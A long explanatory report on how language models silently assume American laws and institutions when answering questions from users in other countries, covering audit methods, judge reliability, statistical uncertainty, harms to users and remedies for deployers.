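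A reasonable standard is to pass any reply that lets a user in another country see that the advice may not apply to them. A reply could do this by asking which country the user is in, stating which country the advice covers, or comparing several countries. A reply that assumes a country without saying so would fail, even if the assumption happened to be right for the user. A reply that gives only general principles would not mislead anyone but might not help either, so it should be counted separately.

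Assuming the most likely country can be reasonable, particularly for a service whose users nearly all live in one place. Asking users which country they mean delays everybody's answer. If an auditor publishes a separate count for each kind of reply, readers who prefer a different standard can rank the models themselves.

### Telling the judge where the user lives

Judges who know more about the user may prefer a different answer. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) started with 1,881 questions that left out something important about the user or the request, then used models to supply the missing details as follow-up questions with answers. For example, a follow-up to "Is coffee good for you?" might establish that the user has high blood pressure.

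Judges then chose between two models' answers. In one set-up nobody saw the extra details, in another only the judges did, and in the last both the judges and the answering models did. The table shows how often the judges preferred each model, with ties making up the rest:

| Who saw the details | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini 1.5 Flash | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
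| Nobody | 39% | 53% | 40% | 49% |
| Judges only | 54% | 46% | 41% | 51% |
| Judges and answering models | 68% | 32% | 53% | 33% |

The models answered without the details in both of the top two rows, so the change between those rows comes from the judging. Model judges switched to preferring GPT-4o once they had the details, while people switched only when the answering models had them too. The human results are less certain, because people judged only 100 questions for each pair of models in each set-up. Their initial preference for Gemini was about 40 questions against 33.

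Details also raised agreement among model judges by about 3 to 11 percentage points and among human judges by about 3 to 9, although most of the human increases were too small to rule out chance.

An audit of institutional assumptions could grade each answer several times, once for each country a user might live in. Malaviya and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4o's answers to questions without details, and found that the answers suited users from Western cultures best. But another model rated the answers, and its scores for cultural background correlated at only 0.53 with people's scores on 25 questions.

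### Measuring agreement between labellers

Two people should label at least a sample of the answers independently. The percentage on which they agree can flatter them, because they will often agree by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the labellers agree. $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each used the labels as often as they actually did, but at random. Suppose two people check 50 answers for an unstated American default:

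| | Second person: yes | Second person: no |
|---|---|---|
| First person: yes | 6 | 4 |
| First person: no | 5 | 35 |

They agree on 41 of the 50, so $p_o$ is 0.82. The first person says yes 10 times and the second 11 times, so chance alone would produce

$$p_e = \frac{10}{50}\cdot\frac{11}{50} + \frac{40}{50}\cdot\frac{39}{50} = 0.668$$

and kappa is (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or 0.46. Agreement of 82% sounds good, but the two people both said yes to only 6 of the 15 answers that either of them flagged.

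Wang and Suresh's labellers had almost the same raw agreement, 83%, but a kappa of 0.78. They used six labels, so they would have agreed by chance on only about a quarter of the answers. Auditors should publish the full table of labels along with kappa, so readers can see which labels caused the disagreements.

### Why residents should check the answers

People who live under a country's institutions can notice problems that a list of facts doesn't cover. For example, a German reader may find it odd that advice on a dismissal dwells on the employer's motive and barely mentions the labour court, even if every sentence is true.

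The best evidence for having residents score the answers comes from research on culture. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 people from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in stories, ideas and advice written by models. All had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. One story set in Bangladesh put a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. None of the ten models tested as judges found more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The residents also missed some errors, since the final set includes ones that models spotted first and residents then confirmed.

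People who live in Germany may not know the deadline for filing a claim at the labour court, so they still need the official source. To score legal advice, the auditor also needs a lawyer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. None passed the written part, and a model judge's grades often differed from those of the official examiners.

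Residents of different countries may also disagree for good reasons. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked five American and five Chinese annotators to rate images of food, clothing and buildings. Ratings were consistent within each group, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. Auditors can use an official source to check how long a benefit lasts, but not to decide whether mentioning the United States in an answer about Korea is helpful or irritating. For questions like that, they should report each country's ratings separately instead of averaging them.

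### Why a model judge may share the skew

A model judge is much cheaper than a panel of residents, but it probably learned from much the same web text as the models it grades. If it has learned that employers can dismiss people without a reason, it may accept an answer that wrongly assumes this about another country.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. The researchers compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when different companies had made them. Using one model's answers as the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models because shared mistakes were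 marked as correct.

Adding a second judge, even one from a different company, helps less than one might expect because the two can agree and both be wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of automatic judge.

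Models may skew toward a country other than the United States. In the study by Lee and colleagues, six models acting as judges, three of them American, gave ratings that were closer overall to those of the Chinese annotators than to those of the American ones. One reason is that the models rarely gave low scores, and the Chinese annotators rated many of the images more generously than the Americans did. Yes-or-no entries, like those on the scoring sheet, leave less room for such leniency than a five-point scale does.

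A judge can also match human ratings better for some groups of people than for others. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), which covered five African communities, GPT-5.5's ratings of stories correlated at 0.88 with those of Luo raters but only 0.28 with those of amaXhosa raters. The human raters were about equally consistent in both communities. An auditor should therefore compare the judge's ratings with human ratings separately for each country.

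Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the results when the fault is rare. Suppose 5% of answers assume American institutions without saying so, and a judge catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the other answers. The measured rate will be (0.80 × 5%) + (0.05 × 95%), or about 8.8%, when the true rate is 5%.

The auditor can reduce these problems by hiding the name of the model being graded and giving the judge the official passage, so that the judge doesn't have to rely on what it has learned. *Poli-Bias* (2026), an audit of answers about international conflicts, also hid the countries' names from its judge and found that this barely changed the scores. That isn't possible here because the judge has to record the country.

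### How existing audits checked their labels

Wang and Suresh avoided model judges because these might share the skew of the models being tested, but a second person checked only a small sample of their labels. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their scoring with a second judge, which can't rule out errors that both judges share. Ceron and colleagues tested their judge against hand-labelled answers, but few of those answers concerned American defaults. The judge used by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues had an easier task, extracting place names. None of these audits reports asking residents of each country to check whether the advice would work.

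### How uncertain is a ten-point difference?

Suppose an auditor asks two models the same 40 questions about each of five countries. The first model gets 140 of its 200 answers right (70%) and the second gets 120 (60%). A model that misunderstands a question about sick pay will probably do so for several countries, so the 200 answers are not independent, and the ten-point lead is weaker evidence of a real difference than it would be if they were.

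*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much grouping related answers can change the estimated uncertainty. One mathematics test has the same 250 questions in ten languages. The standard error, the usual measure of random uncertainty, was 0.86 points when all 2,500 answers were treated as independent and 1.62 points when they were grouped by question.

In the invented example, suppose the models differ on only 20 of the 40 questions. On 12 of them, the first model is right about three countries where the second is wrong. On the other 8, the second is right about two countries where the first is wrong. The first model therefore gains 36 answers and the second gains 16, which produces the lead of 20.

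Because both models answered the same questions, the auditor should calculate the difference for each question and see how much these differences vary. If $s$ is their standard deviation and $Q$ is the number of questions, the standard error is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{Q}} = \frac{36.5}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 5.8 \text{ points}$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction:

| How the auditor treats the answers | 95% interval for the ten-point lead |
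|---|---|
| As 200 independent pairs of answers | 3 to 17 points |
| As 40 groups of five | −1 to 21 points |

With the correct method, the data are compatible with a large lead or none. Writing more questions would help more than asking about more countries. If the differences kept varying this much, the auditor would need a little over 100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise from a model's varying answers, but the repeats don't count as extra questions.

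Resampling gives a similar interval without a formula. A computer draws 40 questions at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates the lead from both models' answers to those questions for all five countries. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for calculations with paired and grouped answers like these.

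A claim about a whole class of models, such as those made in China, requires resampling the models as well. Wang and Suresh resampled both models and prompts as groups. But resampling three models gives only ten different combinations, so an interval for a group that small is rough. Wang and Suresh also repeated the analysis with one model removed at a time. For the American-made models with no added prompt, the gap in China-based answers between Chinese and English prompts was 42.5 points with every model included, and between 33.3 and 54.4 points with one removed.

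The usual confidence intervals can be too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this in simulated tests with up to 100 questions, even after adjusting for groups of related questions. If a model gets all 40 questions about Denmark right, the usual formula gives an accuracy of 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which they recommend for simple percentages, runs from 91% to 100%.

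### Other explanations to rule out

A precise result can still have the wrong explanation. Five problems are likely in this kind of test, and each has a practical control:

| Problem | Control |
|---|---|
| A translated word already names one country's institution. | Use general terms. Ask speakers of the language from several countries which place each question suggests, and rewrite any question that points to one. |
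| The prompts are not how people ask. | Take questions from real conversations, or write each topic both as a short heading and as a person's question. Report the two forms separately. |
| The app knows the user's location. | Use the developer interface with no location or saved history. Then repeat some questions in the app from two countries. |
| The rules have changed since the auditor wrote the answer key. | Date every answer and check it again on the day of the test. List the old rule so that labellers can mark it as outdated. |
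| The model knows less about some countries. | Ask each question with and without the country. Look for unused knowledge only where the model answers correctly once it has the country. |

The wording of a question can affect the result even when the translation is accurate. Two independent translations of each question would show how much the result depends on word choice.

Changed rules can mislead the judge as well as the model being tested. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of research on model judges, warns that a judge with outdated knowledge may prefer the outdated answer. It could, for example, reward a reply that says an early British election still requires the votes of two thirds of MPs. Giving the judge an answer key that shows the date it applies to reduces this risk.

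Differences in knowledge are the hardest to control for. Suppose a model is given 40 questions in Spanish that name no country, and it gives American answers to 20 of them. When the auditor adds "I live in Honduras", the model answers 8 of those 20 correctly. In those 8 cases the model had the Honduran rule available and didn't use it at first. In the other 12 it may never have learned the rule, or it may be applying the American rule despite the prompt. The auditor can compare each wrong answer with the American rule. The questions that apply British or German assumptions can then help show whether the model favours American rules in particular.

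## What does the skew cost users, and what can deployers do about it?

An answer that describes the wrong country's system does lasting damage only if the user believes it, acts on it and discovers the mistake too late to correct it. The audits measured models' answers, not these consequences, which also depend on the user and the office they contact.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

Suppose the employee in Leipzig receives her notice on 2 March 2026, asks an assistant about it in English and reads that her employer needs no reason to dismiss her. She starts looking for another job. In April a friend mentions the labour court, but the deadline for filing a claim was 23 March, and relying on a chatbot is unlikely to excuse a late claim.

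Going to the wrong office usually does less damage. Someone in Glasgow who reads the English rules may contact the Department for Work and Pensions about a disability benefit. Staff there will normally ask for an address and refer them to Social Security Scotland. The applicant loses an afternoon, or perhaps some money if the mistake delays the application.

Unclaimed benefits are the hardest loss to detect. Suppose a man in Sydney who has hardly worked reads in a language model's answer that unemployment benefits require recent earnings, which is true in Ohio. He concludes that he doesn't qualify and never applies for JobSeeker Payment, which requires no work record. Because he never contacts an agency, no official corrects him and no agency has a record of his case. Researchers who rely on complaints and agency records will therefore mostly find mistakes that somebody caught.

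The policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide what they call the "administrative burden" of dealing with the state into learning costs (finding out what exists and who qualifies), compliance costs (forms, documents and appointments) and psychological costs (stress, stigma and loss of control). Wang and Suresh apply the idea to chatbots. An answer based on the wrong country's rules adds learning costs, because the user has to discover that it is wrong and then find the right rule. It can also add compliance costs, as when the employee in Leipzig spends time gathering evidence she doesn't need.

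Herd and Moynihan also argue that these burdens fall hardest on people with the least money, time and education. That seems likely here too, since someone with an accountant or a union adviser has a second chance to catch the error.

The harm to users should be measured against what they would otherwise have done. The man in Sydney is worse off than if he had asked Services Australia, but perhaps no worse off than if he had asked nobody. An assistant that is usually right may reduce the effort of finding out how a service works for most people, including some who would never have found the official page.

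### Who is most at risk?

Migrants who write in their own language face the clearest risk, because models often treat the language of a question as a sign of which country it is about. Wang and Suresh also mention international students and people who grew up speaking a family language in another country.

The error is harder to notice for people in small countries that share a language with a larger one. An Austrian employee who asks in German how long she has to contest a dismissal in court may be given Germany's three-week deadline. In Austria, employees often have only two weeks from receiving the notice. The answer would look local because it would be in her language and mention a labour court, but she could lose her case by relying on it.

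People using a system for the first time risk getting an answer about another country's, even if they have lived in their own country all their lives. Someone who has dealt with a Danish unemployment fund will write *a-kasse* in the question, and that word can be enough to steer a model to the right country, but someone who has just lost their first job may not know it. The people who most need the explanation therefore give the model the fewest clues, and they are also the least able to notice that an answer describes another country.

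### Reported cases and missing evidence

The two reported cases in Wang and Suresh's paper are second-hand. One is the Canadian magazine report about accountants who corrected AI-generated advice during the 2026 tax season. The other is a guide in which a company called Yerty warns that general chatbots bring foreign law into British employment disputes, miss tribunal deadlines and produce weak or invalid submissions. Wang and Suresh don't say how many cases either source covers, and the accountants' cases include only errors that a professional caught.

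There is better evidence that people ask such questions. The Canadian report cited a survey that found widespread use of AI for tax advice among accountants' clients. Ceron and colleagues trained classifiers to sort more than 1.8 million prompts from chatbot users. Among requests for information, about 9% concerned health and 7% money, while law and politics made up at most about 2.3% each. Many of the legal requests were about visas, contracts and insurance claims. People send chatbots so many questions that even 2% could amount to a great many legal ones.

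These figures cover only conversations in English, and they don't show where the users lived or what they did with the answers. Wang and Suresh state that they did not measure whether users notice, trust or act on a wrong-country answer. Without those numbers, nobody can convert an audit's error rate into a rate of harm. Suppose 100 people outside the United States each receive an American answer. If 95 of them notice, the damage is small. If 40 notice, another 40 do nothing with the answer, and an office corrects the mistake for 10 more, the remaining 10 suffer a loss. Every audit published so far is consistent with both outcomes.

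### Learning the wrong constitution

Harm may also build up slowly over many answers that are each harmless on their own. Somebody in Oslo who asks a chatbot about politics for years might come to believe that prime ministers serve fixed terms, or that removing one requires an impeachment. They might then blame the wrong institution for a decision, or expect an election that isn't due. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) argues in its annual report that chatbots are becoming a common starting point for political information, and that they influence both what people see and how they understand issues.

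There are reasons to doubt this argument. People around the world have learned about American courts and presidents from American films and television for decades, so a Norwegian who expects an impeachment may not have got the idea from a chatbot. Most people also learn the basics of their own system at school and from local news. And a chatbot that answers correctly once the country is clear could leave its users better informed than before.

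An experiment could test whether the skew affects what users know about their own political institutions. Researchers would give Norwegian adults a short quiz on Norway's institutions, with questions such as who can remove the prime minister, then randomly assign them to three groups for two months. One group would use an ordinary assistant for a weekly task about public affairs, another would use the same assistant with an instruction that the user lives in Norway, and the third would do the tasks without a chatbot. All three groups would take a second quiz a month after the last task.

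The important measure is how many wrong answers match the American rule, because a general fall in scores could have other causes. If the argument is right, American answers should become more common in the first group than in the second. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% on a single question would take a little over 400 people in each group, which is affordable. If the two assistant groups gave the same answers, the worry about constitutions would look much weaker, at least for effects over a few months.

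### When is it reasonable to assume a country?

Assuming a country is often sensible. A chatbot on a German city's website can answer for Germany without asking, and its users probably don't want a comparison with the United States. Many products can also estimate where their users are. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's privacy policy says that it automatically collects location data derived from users' IP addresses, though that doesn't mean Claude receives the location with each question. Repeated questions annoy people, and Wang and Suresh acknowledge that such questions may burden the newcomers they are meant to help.

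The case for an American default is weaker for a product with users worldwide. OpenAI says in a job advertisement, *Software Engineer, Localization*, that most of its users interact with its products in languages other than English. For questions in English, though, the relevant figure is the share of English-language users who live in the United States.

A deployer can turn these considerations into a rule, which is to ask for the country when

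$$p \times C > a$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the user lives outside the country the model would assume, $C$ is the average loss to such a user from getting the wrong country's answer, and $a$ is the loss from having to answer an extra question.

Suppose one in fifty people who get the wrong country's answer about a dismissal loses a claim worth €5,000 as a result, and that the extra question costs each user 50 cents' worth of time and irritation. The average cost $C$ of a wrong-country answer is then €100. If 40% of a general assistant's users live outside the assumed country, assuming silently costs an average of €40 per question (0.4 × €100), so the assistant should ask. With these numbers, it should ask unless at least 99.5% of its users live in the assumed country. For "Are the shops open on Sunday?", a mistake costs perhaps €1 for a wasted trip. Assuming silently then costs an average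 of 40 cents, less than the 50 cents for asking, so the assistant shouldn't ask.

Stating the country at the start of the answer is a third option. If reading the extra words costs 5 cents and 80% of the users in other countries notice the mismatch in time, the cost is

$$0.05 + p \times 0.2 \times C$$

The table compares the three options for the general assistant and for a German city's website, where 1% of users need another country's rules. All the inputs are invented.

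| Service and question | Assume silently | State the country | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, dismissal | €40.00 | €8.05 | €0.50 |
| General assistant, Sunday shopping | €0.40 | €0.13 | €0.50 |
| City website, dismissal | €1.00 | €0.25 | €0.50 |
| City website, Sunday shopping | €0.01 | €0.05 | €0.50 |

Asking is best only when the stakes are high and the users are spread across countries, and silence is best only when neither is true. Stating the country is best when only one of these is true, and it is close to the best choice in every row but the first.

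The calculation for asking assumes that the model gives the right rule once it knows the country. If it does so only half the time, the cost of asking in the first row rises from 50 cents to €20.50, because half of the users outside the assumed country still get a wrong answer. That is a realistic worry for small and poor countries, so an assistant there needs to send people to an official source as well as ask where they live.

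The rule also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. Ten thousand people who each lose 50 cents' worth of patience count the same as one person who loses a €5,000 claim. A deployer who finds Herd and Moynihan persuasive would give the large loss more weight, which would favour asking more often. A product can also irritate users less by asking once and remembering the answer, provided they can override it for, say, a pension earned abroad.

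### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for how its models should behave, contains nearly the same test in words. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), models should weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of asking a question. They should first try to fill the gap from context or trusted sources. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear, they should usually attempt an answer and say what information would improve it.

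Two examples show how OpenAI applies this. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the approved reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant somewhere else. A reply that only asks whether they mean New York or Minnesota is a violation. Neither reply mentions Rochester, England. But when a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team they mean or cover several. Picking the San Francisco Giants without any context is a violation.

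The two examples suggest how a model should handle the dismissal question, though neither concerns the law or benefits. An answer that applies American law without saying so resembles the bad reply about the Giants. The Rochester example suggests that a model could acceptably answer for the United States if it states that assumption, but the exception for serious mistakes suggests asking the user when a court deadline is at stake.

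Under OpenAI's guidelines, models should offer suicide and crisis resources "ideally tailored to the user's location". In one approved reply to a distressed user whose country is unknown, the model gives the American crisis number, says it is for the United States, and advises people elsewhere to look for local services. The reply is honest about the number's scope, but a distressed user outside the United States still has to find local help.

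The guidelines also call for a short disclaimer on legal, medical and financial questions, saying that the assistant is not a professional or that the user should see one. Such disclaimers are of limited help. "Consult a lawyer" is good advice in Leipzig, but it doesn't tell the employee that the preceding paragraph described Ohio law, or that she has three weeks to find a lawyer.

Companies building on OpenAI's models can override the guidance on assumptions, so a deployer can require the model to ask about the country every time. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the document clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions such as how many weeks of unemployment insurance an Australian can claim.

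*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests of whether models follow the guidelines. Questions that name no country would fit naturally in any such test suite.

### Asking and stating the scope

Wang and Suresh recommend asking users for the location, or comparing several countries or stating the scope at the start, but they call for tests of whether any of this helps users. The indirect evidence for asking is good, since models give better answers when given the country, at least for places they have good information about.

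The evidence for scope statements is thinner. The audit by Ceron and colleagues counted American answers as acceptable if they carried a clear warning, but it didn't test whether someone skimming on a phone would notice the warning or know where to look next. Naming the country in the first sentence seems better than naming it in the last, because readers may stop once they have what looks like an answer.

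Developers also face commercial pressure to drop caveats. OpenAI's notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, list fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements, and many users will welcome that. But a developer who trains a model to drop caveats needs to make sure it keeps ones like "this is the rule in the United States", which are more useful than a general warning to check important facts.

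### Telling the model where the user is

A deployer who already knows the users' country can name it in the system prompt instead of asking. For an Austrian union, the instruction might read "Our members live in Austria unless they say otherwise. Answer for Austria and name it in your first sentence." This is probably the easiest effective remedy for a service with users in one country. Several leading models scored almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions about named jurisdictions, which supports this approach, but the weaker models' results on German law show that it won't help a model that doesn't know the rules.

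Knowing the user's country may not be enough. A deployer serving the whole United Kingdom also needs to know whether the user is in Scotland, and one serving the United States needs to know the user's state. A fixed instruction also fails people whose problem crosses a border, such as someone from Vienna who works in Munich, so the example includes "unless they say otherwise".

Adding sample questions and answers to the prompt may make a model's answers worse. When the Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British public services, it found that models given examples wrote shorter and less accurate answers, with more information that gov.uk did not support. Deployers who want to use examples should compare the results with and without them.

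Location settings can also introduce the error they are meant to prevent. In an April 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a developer reported asking GPT-5.5 "What country am I in?" through the API. The model answered that it didn't know. When the developer made the web search tool available without setting a location, the model answered that they appeared to be in the United States. Asked why, it quoted an instruction the developer hadn't written: "The user is in an estimated location of United States." The tool settings returned by the server also listed the United States as the country.

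Someone replied in the thread that this was expected and recommended that developers set the location themselves. The original poster objected that they didn't know where their users were, and that this was a poor reason to assume America. They found that sending an "approximate" location with no country stopped the default. Another participant didn't get the same message when they tested it, so the default may not apply to every set-up. OpenAI may also have changed it since. Still, anyone building a service with this tool should ask it the same question before launch.

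Here the American assumption came from a setting, not from anything the model had learned. A developer can fix it in one line, but better training data would not remove it.

### Does web search help?

Web search ought to help because it can bring up a current official page from the right country. In the audit by Ceron and colleagues, it didn't do so reliably. Across the three models, the share of answers with an unstated American default rose from 9.13% without search to 13.13% with it. The models differed greatly:

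| Model | Factual questions, no search | Factual questions, search | Analysis or advice, no search | Analysis or advice, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

Search lowered the failure rate only for Gemini, and that reduction was statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues report no significant effect for Claude or GPT-5.4, but their test could detect only a decrease. Claude's failure rate roughly doubled on both kinds of question, and GPT-5.4's more than tripled on requests for analysis or advice, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that search made no difference to them.

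Several things could explain the increases. An English search that names no country may return mostly American pages. Answers based on search may also name more agencies and products, which gives the model judge more to flag. Human labellers agreed less about this fault than about any other. GPT-5.4's increase could also come from the location default described on the developer forum. If the researchers left the location unset, the model may have received an instruction that its user was American. That can't explain the increase for Claude, which another company makes.

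Web search can also make the skew more harmful. Ceron and colleagues cite research showing that people trust answers more when they come with a web search. A user in Leipzig may find a wrong answer more convincing if it links to three American government pages than if it has no sources.

These results concern open search on questions that don't name a country. A deployer could instead tell the model which country applies and restrict the search to that government's websites. This design is more promising because it would keep the wrong country's pages from reaching the model, but the audit did not test it.

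### Local data and public assistants

For countries with little text online, a setting or a search can't supply information that nobody has written down. Someone has to collect the questions people ask there, along with correct answers. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, describes efforts to gather real questions and answers on maternal and newborn health. It says the work is expensive and laborious, and that organizations usually collect such data for their own use. Even when they share it, they have rarely checked it well enough for other organizations or model developers to rely on.

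The think tank also argues that covering more languages is not enough, which fits the evidence on institutions. People could more easily read American health advice if it were translated into Swahili, but they still wouldn't know which clinic to visit. New data also needs a clear label for the place it describes, or a model may learn a rule without learning where it applies. Labels helped only a little in the experiment with labelled news articles, so better data may work best when an assistant can look it up instead of relying on training alone.

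Some governments are adapting general models or building their own assistants. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. OpenAI promises that localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. That promise is an important safeguard against a government that wants a flattering account of its history. It shouldn't prevent an assistant from giving Estonians and Americans different answers about sick pay, because those answers describe different laws.

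The British government has tested GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that draws its answers from gov.uk. In a January 2024 report on the first pilot, the developers said that nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but that accuracy fell short of what the site required. Models have improved a great deal since. The design removes most of the risk of American answers because every source describes Britain, but the assistant could still give English rules to people in Scotland, since the Scottish government publishes much of its guidance elsewhere.

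For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading general chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and graded the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, but several models gave one British nation's rules as though they applied across the UK. Some also presented outdated figures as current, which matters when a figure determines what a person is entitled to.

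Charities and researchers do much of this testing in Britain. Full Fact says it began its project because no independent, public-interest system existed for checking chatbots' answers. At the launch of the ODI's research, Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, said that British AI regulation currently rests on principles rather than detailed rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. A principle such as fairness or transparency could cover wrong-country answers, but it doesn't require anyone to count them.

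Public bodies that buy an assistant can measure the skew themselves. The ODI found that smaller, cheaper models often performed about as well as large ones on questions about British public services, and its research director, Elena Simperl, warned governments against long contracts because model rankings change so quickly. A council in Cardiff could put the questions about prescriptions and disability benefits to each candidate model before signing a contract, and repeat them whenever the supplier replaces the model.
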